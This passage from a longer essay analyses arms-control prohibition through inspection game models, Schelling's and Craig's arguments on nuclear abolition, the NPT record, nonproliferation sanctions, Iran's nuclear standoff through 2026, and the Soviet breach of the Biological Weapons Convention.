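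[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by preventing arming and conflict, which is the most A can offer B as a reward. G is what B gains from the new weapon, compared with what B would have if A caught and punished it. k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because B succeeds and A sees the new weapon or because A catches B first. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

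Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10 and k is 1, and that G, the gain from cheating, is 40 under a ban on all nuclear weapons and 30 under a limit of 100. Under the ban, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 7, so A must have at least a 62.5% chance of detecting the effort. Under the limit, a 37.5% chance is enough. The limit therefore needs much less monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman also conclude, because cheating on a ban changes the balance of power more.

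B can allow only so much monitoring without endangering its security. If it reveals too much, A may gain more by using what it has learned to attack or outbuild B than by keeping the deal. Suppose the most access B can safely allow gives A a 50% chance of detection. The two states can then agree to a limit of 100 weapons, which requires a 37.5% chance, but not to zero, which requires 62.5%.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could admit enough inspectors for A to see any cheating at once. Both would then face the same military situation as without a deal, and would save the cost of arming in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

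Their result relies on the assumption that enough access makes arming visible. This is reasonable for reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and work slowly, but much less so for a few kilograms of plutonium that a state made decades ago and has since hidden. The model covers new efforts to arm, so the last weapons in an old arsenal may be even harder to ban than it implies.

The conflict between transparency and security is worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when it is kept near other military secrets. A state with a free press and civilian-owned nuclear plants has less to fear from inspectors than a dictatorship whose army owns the plants and protects the regime.

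Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in three periods. Between the world wars, France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was small.

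Iraq's government concealed parts of its weapons programmes for years after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it feared the United States would use those inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003.

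A government that intends to cheat will also call inspectors spies, so such cases are hard to interpret. Iraq is useful evidence because it obstructed inspections when it had little to hide, but it also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share suggests how widespread the problem may be, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, still lists proving compliance without inviting espionage among the technical challenges for new agreements.

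### The race to rearm

Even if inspection were perfect, some people would still know how to build a bomb. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, restated an argument from his 1962 article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament. He compared a disarmed nuclear power to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Schelling thought it useful to ask how many weapons a government could make, and how soon. The United States took about five years to make its first two. India, which has already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

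Schelling doubted that inspectors could do much about this. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. Only the fear of a whistle-blower might make a government hesitate. He thought a "responsible" government would keep some material ready for war and assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

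In a serious crisis, each would then hurry to rebuild. The first to finish might bomb its enemy's nuclear facilities and demand surrender, or threaten to bomb unless the enemy let it search for them. Schelling predicted "a nervous world" in which perhaps a dozen countries had plans to rebuild at short notice and to strike first at each other's facilities. He added that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and that a government invented, built and used them before the war ended.

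How dangerous this would be depends on how much the first side to finish rearming gains. Suppose two disarmed rivals in a crisis can each wait or rearm, with the payoffs of the assurance game: each gets 4 if both wait and 2 if both rearm, and if only one rearms, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each will wait if it is at least 50% sure that the other will. If the first to finish can destroy the other's means of rebuilding, the payoff for waiting while the other rearms might fall from 1 to −17, and each would have to be at least 95% sure. If a late starter can still rebuild safely, that payoff might be 1.75, and each would have to be only 20% sure.

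The American writer Jonathan Schell relied on such safety in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that states scrap their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that anyone who cheated or attacked would expect the victims to rearm and retaliate. Perkovich (2020) gives an argument for this idea in *The Logic of Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. If such deterrence failed, the war would do less harm than one between today's arsenals, because far fewer weapons would exist. He also gives the objection that in a crisis each side might assume the other was about to rebuild, and rush to do so first.

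Schell's proposal needs laboratories that can survive an attack, but inspectors would have to visit them to check that nobody was building bombs there, and a rival would then know where to strike. Schelling raises the same difficulty about schemes to store warheads away from their missiles, because inspectors would reveal the locations. A state could keep its laboratories secret to protect them, but then other states could not tell whether it was cheating.

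Schelling does see some ways to calm the race. Disarmed states could announce that they would answer any rearmament with their own. In a crisis, they might even negotiate a "rearmament agreement" under which each side built a small deterrent and the existing inspectors made sure it stayed small.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, replied that he had exaggerated the danger. It argued that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that they would not have disarmed without first reaching a political settlement. The claim about material is more convincing for a hidden arsenal than for one or two hidden bombs, which could be enough in a world without any others. A political settlement would help, but it might not last as long as the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

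Schelling compared this nervous world with the world of 2009, in which he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers and expected large cuts by the United States and Russia. What has happened since weakens his argument. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment and Nagasaki University, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) report that China is expanding its arsenal faster than ever before. They add that the United States and Russia have broken, left or suspended all but one of their arms-control agreements.

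### The last two or three holders

Campbell Craig, a scholar of international politics at Cardiff University, thinks that complete and irreversible disarmament is impossible among sovereign states. States have banned poison gas, but he considers nuclear weapons different because a few thermonuclear missiles can devastate any country, they are easy to hide, and an advanced state can rebuild them quickly. Some nuclear states might well disarm, Craig says. But once only two or three still had weapons, each would have to consider that another might secretly keep some, or that a disarmed state might rearm, and then dominate the world. They might disarm in public while keeping secret stocks, but Craig thinks they would more likely foresee the problem and stop well before zero.

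He asks Western supporters of abolition to imagine that the last two nuclear powers are the United States under President Bernie Sanders and a Russia whose neo-Stalinist leader has designs on Europe. He then asks whether they would want the United States to disarm, with no chance of rearming, when Russia could easily cheat.

To be 95% sure that none of the eight other nuclear states is cheating, a government must be about 99.4% sure that each one is complying, if the states act independently. No method of inspection in 1960 or since has come close to such certainty about small hidden stocks, though this does not prove that disarmament is impossible.

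Craig's argument also depends on how much a nuclear monopoly would be worth. He says the American monopoly of the 1940s repeatedly forced the Soviet Union to back down, though James Byrnes had found the bomb of little use in negotiations. Later wars also suggest that a monopoly has limits. Schelling counts some eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, including the American wars in Korea and Vietnam and Britain's war with Argentina. The nuclear side never used them, and its enemies fought anyway. But few of these wars threatened the nuclear side's survival, and for most of the period other nuclear powers might have responded. A state that cheated in a disarmed world would face no other nuclear powers, so its monopoly could be worth more than these wars suggest.

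Craig accepts that a perfect missile defence could solve the problem by making a hidden arsenal useless, but he doubts that anyone could build such a defence. He supports a world government with the power to check every state and stop it from rearming. He admits that this is utopian, and that such a government might become a tyranny nobody could escape. He rejects an arsenal of parts ready for assembly as a halfway measure that responds to the risk of cheating without removing it.

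American "realists", who see world politics as a struggle for security among states with no higher authority, accept much of this reasoning but reject the remedy. Payne (2021), in *Deterrence and Disarmament*, sets out their case that states will not give up weapons they think they need to survive until international politics has become reliably cooperative. Realists see no prospect of that in the foreseeable future, so they conclude that governments should maintain nuclear deterrence. Craig answers that deterrence may work for a long time, but a war that kills everyone would still be possible.

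### Conditions for abolition

*Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by George Perkovich and James Acton, took a more practical approach and asked what governments would have to settle before they could disarm. It drew 17 responses from around the world. Perkovich found in 2020 that most of these questions were still open. No nuclear-armed state has said in detail what it would accept as disarmament. Governments would have to decide whether former nuclear powers could keep missiles, space rockets, reactors and weapons laboratories, and what to do with the material from old warheads. They would also have to decide whether all nine nuclear states must disarm together, and whether one state's refusal would release the others from their commitment to disarm.

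Inspectors would probably also need more access in countries that have never had the bomb. Today the arsenals of the great powers help deter a new nuclear state. In a disarmed world, the first country to acquire a bomb would face no such arsenals, so other countries would want earlier warning.

Perkovich writes that all sides largely avoid the question of enforcement. The United Nations Security Council is the obvious enforcer, but five nuclear powers can veto its decisions, which was Baruch's complaint in 1946. Some writers have suggested that an international body should be able to rebuild nuclear weapons to defeat a state that cheated. This would give the victims some protection, but states would have to trust whoever controlled that body.

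Perkovich wants critics who object that somebody would cheat to say how many weapons the cheat would get, whether it could deliver them, and whether it would win the war that followed. They should also, he thinks, compare the risks of a disarmed world with those of deterrence, multiplying the probability of each failure by its consequences. If a war between full arsenals would kill 100 times as many people as a war with a few rebuilt weapons, the disarmed world would be safer unless its nuclear wars were more than 100 times as likely. Nobody knows either ratio. But even a few weapons could cause a catastrophe. Perkovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 18 relatively low-yield weapons, used mainly against military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within weeks.

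The 2025 study concentrates on the political conditions for disarmament. Pakistan would need to trust a disarmed India that had larger conventional forces, and Estonia would need to believe that NATO could defend it from Russia without nuclear weapons. Payne's realists say that political change has to come before disarmament, but Perkovich and colleagues think that better relations can make governments more willing to limit their weapons, and that limits can in turn improve relations. They quote the former American senator Sam Nunn, who compares abolition to a mountain whose summit is hard to see before the climbers reach base camp.

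For now, the study recommends what it calls stabilised competition. Nuclear powers would accept that none of them can escape retaliation, limit their missile defences, give up plans for a first strike on each other's arsenals where such plans would provoke a new build-up, and cut forces that are larger than deterrence requires. The study rates the political prospects for much of this as poor, though better than those for abolition.

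Perkovich notes that some supporters of abolition would be satisfied if arms racing ended and arsenals became very small. They doubt that removing the last few weapons would add enough safety to justify the intrusive control of every country's reactors, laboratories and rockets that it might require.

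## The nuclear record since 1968: treaties, sanctions and states that gave up the bomb

No two nuclear rivals have disarmed together down to their last few warheads, so the predictions about that stage remain untested. The rest of the argument has been tested for decades. Since 1968 almost every government has promised by treaty never to build a nuclear weapon. Some have broken that promise, and a few have given up weapons or programmes they already had.

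The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members count as non-nuclear. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, check that they don't divert material from reactors and fuel plants to bombs. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The five nuclear members promise not to help anyone else get the bomb, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though with no deadline. Any member may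 leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

In 1946 the Americans and Soviets had argued about which of them should make itself vulnerable first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids that dispute by requiring states without the bomb to abstain at once and the five countries with it to disarm at some unstated time. Many states could accept those five countries' lead because they worried more about a neighbour's bomb than about a superpower's. Argentina gains from abstaining if Brazil abstains too, whatever Washington and Moscow do, so the treaty works partly as a set of regional assurance games.

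### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. China tested in 1964, Israel had a bomb by the late 1960s, India tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built bombs and later dismantled them. Of these six, only North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state before building a bomb.

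Other forecasts of the time also named countries that never built the bomb. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a published debate among scholars of nuclear politics, quotes a CIA memorandum of May 1957. In it, the CIA expected weapons programmes in France, Sweden and China, considered it almost certain that West Germany would follow France, and thought Japan would probably build its own bomb. Of these five countries, only France and China did so.

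Still, Kennedy's figure is a generous standard for judging the treaty. He was warning of what might happen if policy failed. American intelligence was less alarmed in the same year, 1963, when it judged that India probably wouldn't start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese test. A year later, after the test, it put the odds that India would do so at better than even. Forecasts that change so much in a year cannot show how many nuclear powers there would have been without a treaty.

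### Smaller arsenals, but no disarmed great power

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the total had fallen by an estimated 83%, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Nuclear warheads, January 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
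| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The United States and Russia have almost 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. China has about 620, up from about 600 a year earlier, and the other six nuclear states together have roughly 1,100. Kristensen and Korda report that the world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number of usable warheads grew by about 130 in a year, though part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russian forces. The two countries appear to be dismantling fewer warheads each year, so the world total may soon start to rise.

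None of the five nuclear members of the NPT has disarmed, more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. The last-to-disarm incentive explains only part of this, because it is strong only near zero. Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its usable stockpile and the United States roughly 3,700. If each cut to 1,000, a rival that hid 20 extra warheads would have only 2% more, so fear of cheating cannot explain why they have not cut that far. Their other reasons include plans to strike each other's missiles, concern about China's growth, and attachment to their status as nuclear powers.

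### Giving up bombs and programmes

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its white-minority government had finished six bombs when President de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk disclosed the bombs to parliament in 1993. IAEA inspectors studied the production records, visited the sites and found no sign that any bomb material was missing.

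American sanctions did not stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, and Saunders and colleagues list those of 1975 to 1982 among the notable failures. By 1989 the threat to the country had eased, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet influence in southern Africa was shrinking. The government could also see that white rule was ending. The case disproves the claim that no state will give up the bomb while others keep it. It is much weaker evidence about Russia or the United States, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed enemy that could exploit its disarmament.

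Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

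Högklint, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, blames the memorandum's non-binding assurances and recommends binding guarantees or conventional military support for states that disarm. Baruch had said in 1946 that a country giving up its bombs needed more than words, but Ukraine got little protection beyond such assurances. It is less clear whether the warheads would have saved Ukraine. It would have had to take control of them from Moscow, build the industry to maintain them and defy both the United States and Russia while its economy was collapsing. But a government now deciding whether to disarm knows what happened to Ukraine and can only guess how it would have fared with nuclear weapons.

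Libya was years away from a bomb when Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, including centrifuges bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. In exchange he received relief from sanctions and informal assurances about his security. In 2011 NATO aircraft, with American backing, helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. Libya is only loosely comparable to a state that already has nuclear weapons, but Qaddafi's fall still made disarming look more dangerous to any ruler with the same enemies.

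### Members that cheated

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme, part of which enriched uranium with electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned. The earlier inspections had missed the programme because they covered only declared sites. In the inspection game, the chance of detection was high at those sites and close to zero elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and some access to undeclared places, but states may refuse to sign it.

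North Korea built a bomb even though other governments had found out about its programme. It joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1992 IAEA analysts had evidence that it had understated its plutonium production. A deal with the United States in 1994, the Agreed Framework, froze its plutonium programme for eight years. The Americans were slow to deliver the promised benefits, the North Koreans secretly began to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in October 2006.

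Other governments therefore had almost four years to respond after North Korea's open declaration, and longer after the first evidence of cheating. But a long response window protects nobody if the other parties have no response they are willing to use. The United Nations Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. War would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, at terrible risk, and North Korea traded too little with the United States to lose much from American penalties.

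### Iran's limits and their collapse

Iran's case is harder to interpret, because the United States withdrew from the deal that restrained it. Iran belongs to the NPT and says its programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Its 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

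President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war.

The bombing damaged the plants, and Iran kept inspectors out of the sites that had been hit. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could no longer tell where the enriched uranium was or how much remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Its last estimate was about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that he wasn't saying Iran had one. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month.

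The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again that same month, and their opening strike killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Diplomacy since then has repeatedly stalled:

- In June an interim deal was supposed to let inspectors back into the enrichment sites, as India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon* (2026) reported. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says that fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire, according to Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo về vũ khí*, a Vietnamese news report.
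- By October the talks had broken down again over the enriched uranium, with no permanent truce, according to Российская газета's *Обогащенный уран стал яблоком раздора* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper.
- In November the IAEA was still asking Iran to take gradual steps that would let inspectors return, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* reported. Araghchi said that the stockpile would not leave the country and that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", in an interview summarised by JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*.
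- On 4 December Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that no direct talks were planned, mainly because of Iran's preconditions.

For about three years, inspectors could check the limits set by the 2015 agreement and found that Iran kept them, which critics of prohibition say cannot be done. The agreement failed because one American president could undo what another had agreed to. Jervis had warned that leaders cannot bind their successors. The two wars destroyed equipment and killed people who knew how to run the programme, but outsiders are now less likely than in 2018 to notice if Iran rushes to build a bomb, and Iran would start with much better material.

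### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Sanctions look like a poor way to enforce a prohibition, judging by these cases. Saunders and colleagues discuss a 2018 book by the American political scientist Nicholas Miller, who counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a country with an active nuclear weapons programme. The sanctions worked in three cases, or about 14%.

Miller thinks this count misses most of the effect. In his earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting a programme. A leader who expects heavy sanctions never starts one, so nobody imposes sanctions and the count omits the case. Leaders who start anyway have usually decided they can bear the penalty.

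Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose 20 governments would each gain 10 from a secret bomb and each face an 80% chance of detection. Fifteen depend on American trade and protection and would lose 20 if caught. The other five are isolated and would lose 1. A dependent government can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 from cheating, so it abstains. An isolated one can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so it starts a programme and continues even if sanctioned. The sanctions imposed would therefore fail every time, although the threat of them had stopped 15 of the 20 potential programmes.

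The record would look the same if the 15 had never wanted a bomb, so Miller compared the periods before and after a change in US law. In the mid-1970s, Congress required the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards the bomb. Before then, leaders could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish a friendly country. If Miller is right, dependence on the United States should have made governments less likely to start weapons programmes particularly after the laws passed.

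He tested this with worldwide country statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. His measures of dependence covered economic and security ties. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred dependent states from starting them, so only isolated, inward-looking governments still tried. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile from about the time of the article, reports that nearly a dozen countries began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards. That is roughly one every two years before 1980 and one every 17 years since.

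South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory too. Both depended heavily on the United States, but they had begun their programmes before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment. They stopped when Washington threatened them with a larger penalty than they had planned for. Miller's book also allows for governments that expect American sanctions but face much broader international ones. This may explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

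A threat of punishment also deters only if compliance brings relief. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has damaged its own policy by punishing adversaries that complied. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions until the Americans invaded. His other examples are Libya, the slow delivery of benefits to North Korea, and the US withdrawal from the Iran deal.

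Suppose, in the inspection game, that sanctions impose a loss of D on a state even when nobody has caught it cheating. Getting caught then makes it worse off by only L − D, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from B/(B + L) to B/(B + L − D). If the gain B and the loss L are both 10, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection when compliance brings full relief from sanctions. If the state loses 8 even when it complies, they need 83%. If it loses the full 10, only certain detection will deter it.

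Coe, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, applies similar reasoning to rewards. Miller had concluded, citing France and Pakistan, that offers of help worked less well than sanctions. Coe replies that both governments expected American help whether or not they stopped their nuclear weapons programs, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. He thinks rewards could work if they were credible and generous enough.

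### Other reasons for abstaining

Timing complicates Miller's result, because several things changed at once in the 1970s. The NPT took effect in 1970. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict exports of nuclear equipment. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, suspects that the difference Miller finds after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty. Miller did account for whether each country had ratified it, and dependence on the United States still mattered. But this cannot rule out that the treaty changed expectations everywhere, including among states that hadn't joined.

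Many scholars give the NPT little credit. A memo on the Stanton Foundation's website lists the explanations they prefer: security, pressure or rewards from great powers, alliances, access to technology, domestic economic interests, and ideas of national identity. It finds that most of these accounts treat the treaty as marginal or irrelevant. Fuhrmann, however, argues that a treaty helps by stating what is forbidden, which makes it easier to justify penalties and to persuade other countries to join them.

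Export controls seem to explain the decline less well than Miller's account does. Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same debate, points out that suppliers such as France and West Germany wanted to sell, that much nuclear equipment also has civilian uses, and that the United States struggled to control the trade in the 1970s and 1980s. These points suggest that the suppliers' group was not the main cause of the decline, but Sarkar also uses them against Miller, because the American policy in Miller's explanation was also supposed to restrain exporters.

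She also doubts that the threat of sanctions was as reliable as the laws suggest. President Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after 1978. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, so it tolerated Pakistan's bomb programme and sent military aid. Miller's theory allows for a few exceptions, but each one gave other governments a reason to think that a country useful to the United States might escape sanctions.

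The effect of alliances is harder to separate from that of sanctions. Miller counts American troops in a country as a form of dependence, since their withdrawal would hurt it. But the troops also protect the country, so it has less need for a bomb. Protection alone was evidently not enough, as South Korea and Taiwan were American allies when they started their nuclear programmes. Both were losing confidence in their alliances, however, because President Nixon had withdrawn a division from South Korea and opened relations with China. The United States stopped both programmes by threatening to remove the protection that remained, so the alliance and the sanction worked through the same dependence.

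The Soviet Union may have mattered as much as American pressure in limiting the spread of the bomb. Miller traces the stricter American policy to fear of a chain reaction. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began to move towards a bomb after China's test, and that American efforts helped to stop all of them except India. Coe answers that the chain reaction cannot have been very strong if the United States could stop so many countries, and that Washington could have let a few friends arm. In his view, Washington did not do so because the Soviet Union would then have let its own friends arm, and both superpowers would have lost influence. He argues that they therefore worked together to keep everyone else from getting the bomb.

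If Coe is right, the ban on spreading nuclear weapons succeeded partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both gained from it and neither had to give up anything. That helps explain why they cooperated on this treaty during the Cold War but failed to agree in 1946. It also makes the treaty a weaker precedent for a ban that binds the strongest rivals themselves, since such a ban can't rely on their shared interest in restraining others.

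The simplest explanation is that most countries never wanted the bomb. It is expensive, it alarms neighbours, and many states have no enemy that it would deter. Fuhrmann compares Miller's approach to judging a speed limit by the drivers who obey it as well as by the tickets police write. But some drivers would not speed even if there were no limit. Similarly, the compliance of Iceland or Fiji is very weak evidence of whether a prohibition can restrain a government that wants what it forbids.

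Low demand cannot fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, because nearly a dozen governments started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and several of them stopped. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence that prohibition can work than the many treaty members that never wanted the bomb, since both faced dangerous enemies and had the skill to continue. In both cases, enforcement required a protector that could detect the programme, provided a great deal of support, and was willing to withdraw that support from a friendly state.

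### The treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules and required both to exchange data and admit inspectors. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Kristensen and Korda note that the treaty's declarations used to provide official figures on both forces, and that nuclear-armed states are becoming more secretive. The treaty's limit was high enough to make small-scale cheating pointless, but it still lapsed for political reasons, without any discovery of a hidden arsenal.

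NPT members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, the first because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East and the second because Russia objected to passages on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. The next was due to open in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after New START expired and with Iran, a non-nuclear member, under attack by a nuclear member and by a nuclear state outside the treaty. In 1995, members extended the NPT indefinitely. This made the non-nuclear states' pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons permanent and left them with less leverage over the five nuclear members, which had promised to negotiate disarmament.

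Other governments grew frustrated with those five and wrote a full prohibition. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

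A nuclear-armed state could join the treaty in two ways. It could destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors verify the result, much as South Africa did. Or it could join while still armed, take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them on an agreed schedule, within the ten-year limit the members have set. Neither route requires rivals to disarm, so the first nuclear power to join would be disarming alone. The treaty's supporters expect it to work gradually, by stigmatizing nuclear weapons until governments no longer want to be associated with them. For now it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons when they joined, almost all of which had already promised under the NPT not to build any.

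## Since 1969: bans on biological weapons, blinding lasers, human cloning and encryption

Nuclear weapons may be unusually hard to ban, because nothing else gives a state so much power over its rivals. Governments and scientists have also tried to stop or restrict biological weapons, blinding lasers, human cloning and strong encryption. The ban on biological weapons began when a superpower gave them up unilaterally, contrary to the argument against prohibition that no government will disarm alone.

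### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the American programme had just succeeded after 25 years. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile. It kept only defensive research.

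The United States could give up its biological weapons first because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Some of Nixon's advisers also feared that biological weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Public pressure mattered too. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the chemical and biological treaties, links the decision to anger over American tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Military usefulness still counted, however, and although Nixon ended the use of defoliants in 1970, he granted the army's request to keep using tear gas.

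States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that a member that suspects cheating can turn to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Some former participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The claim helps excuse their work, but it is plausible, because without inspectors the United States had no good way to prove that it had disarmed.

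The first public sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and dozens of people died. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a Russian magazine reported in November that an explosion at a military site had released deadly bacteria. The following June, the authorities told residents that the cause was contaminated meat from illegal market stalls, and they refused to let independent scientists investigate. Soviet medical experts gave the United States no information for nine years. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened.

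Defectors clarified most of what the accident had left uncertain. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, reports that the American and British governments were still openly challenging Russia about the Soviet programme in 1993. Years later, Western experts had still not managed to visit the Defence Ministry's part of it.

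The case supports the argument's third premise, that parties cannot fully check on one another. Moscow ran a very large programme for about 17 years under the convention before admitting it. Detection alone would not have been enough to stop it. The United States suspected a violation from 1980 but had no penalty ready that would have hurt the Soviet Union more than Cold War quarrels already did.

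The Soviet case counts against the second premise, that a sole holder gains a decisive advantage. For almost two decades the Soviet Union had a vast biological weapons programme and its main rival had none, yet it won no known concession or war as a result. It could not threaten anyone with weapons that it denied having, and using them against the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation. This is reassuring only about technologies that leave a rival able to retaliate. A secret weapon that could disable the other side's nuclear forces would be much more useful to a state that broke a ban.

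### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

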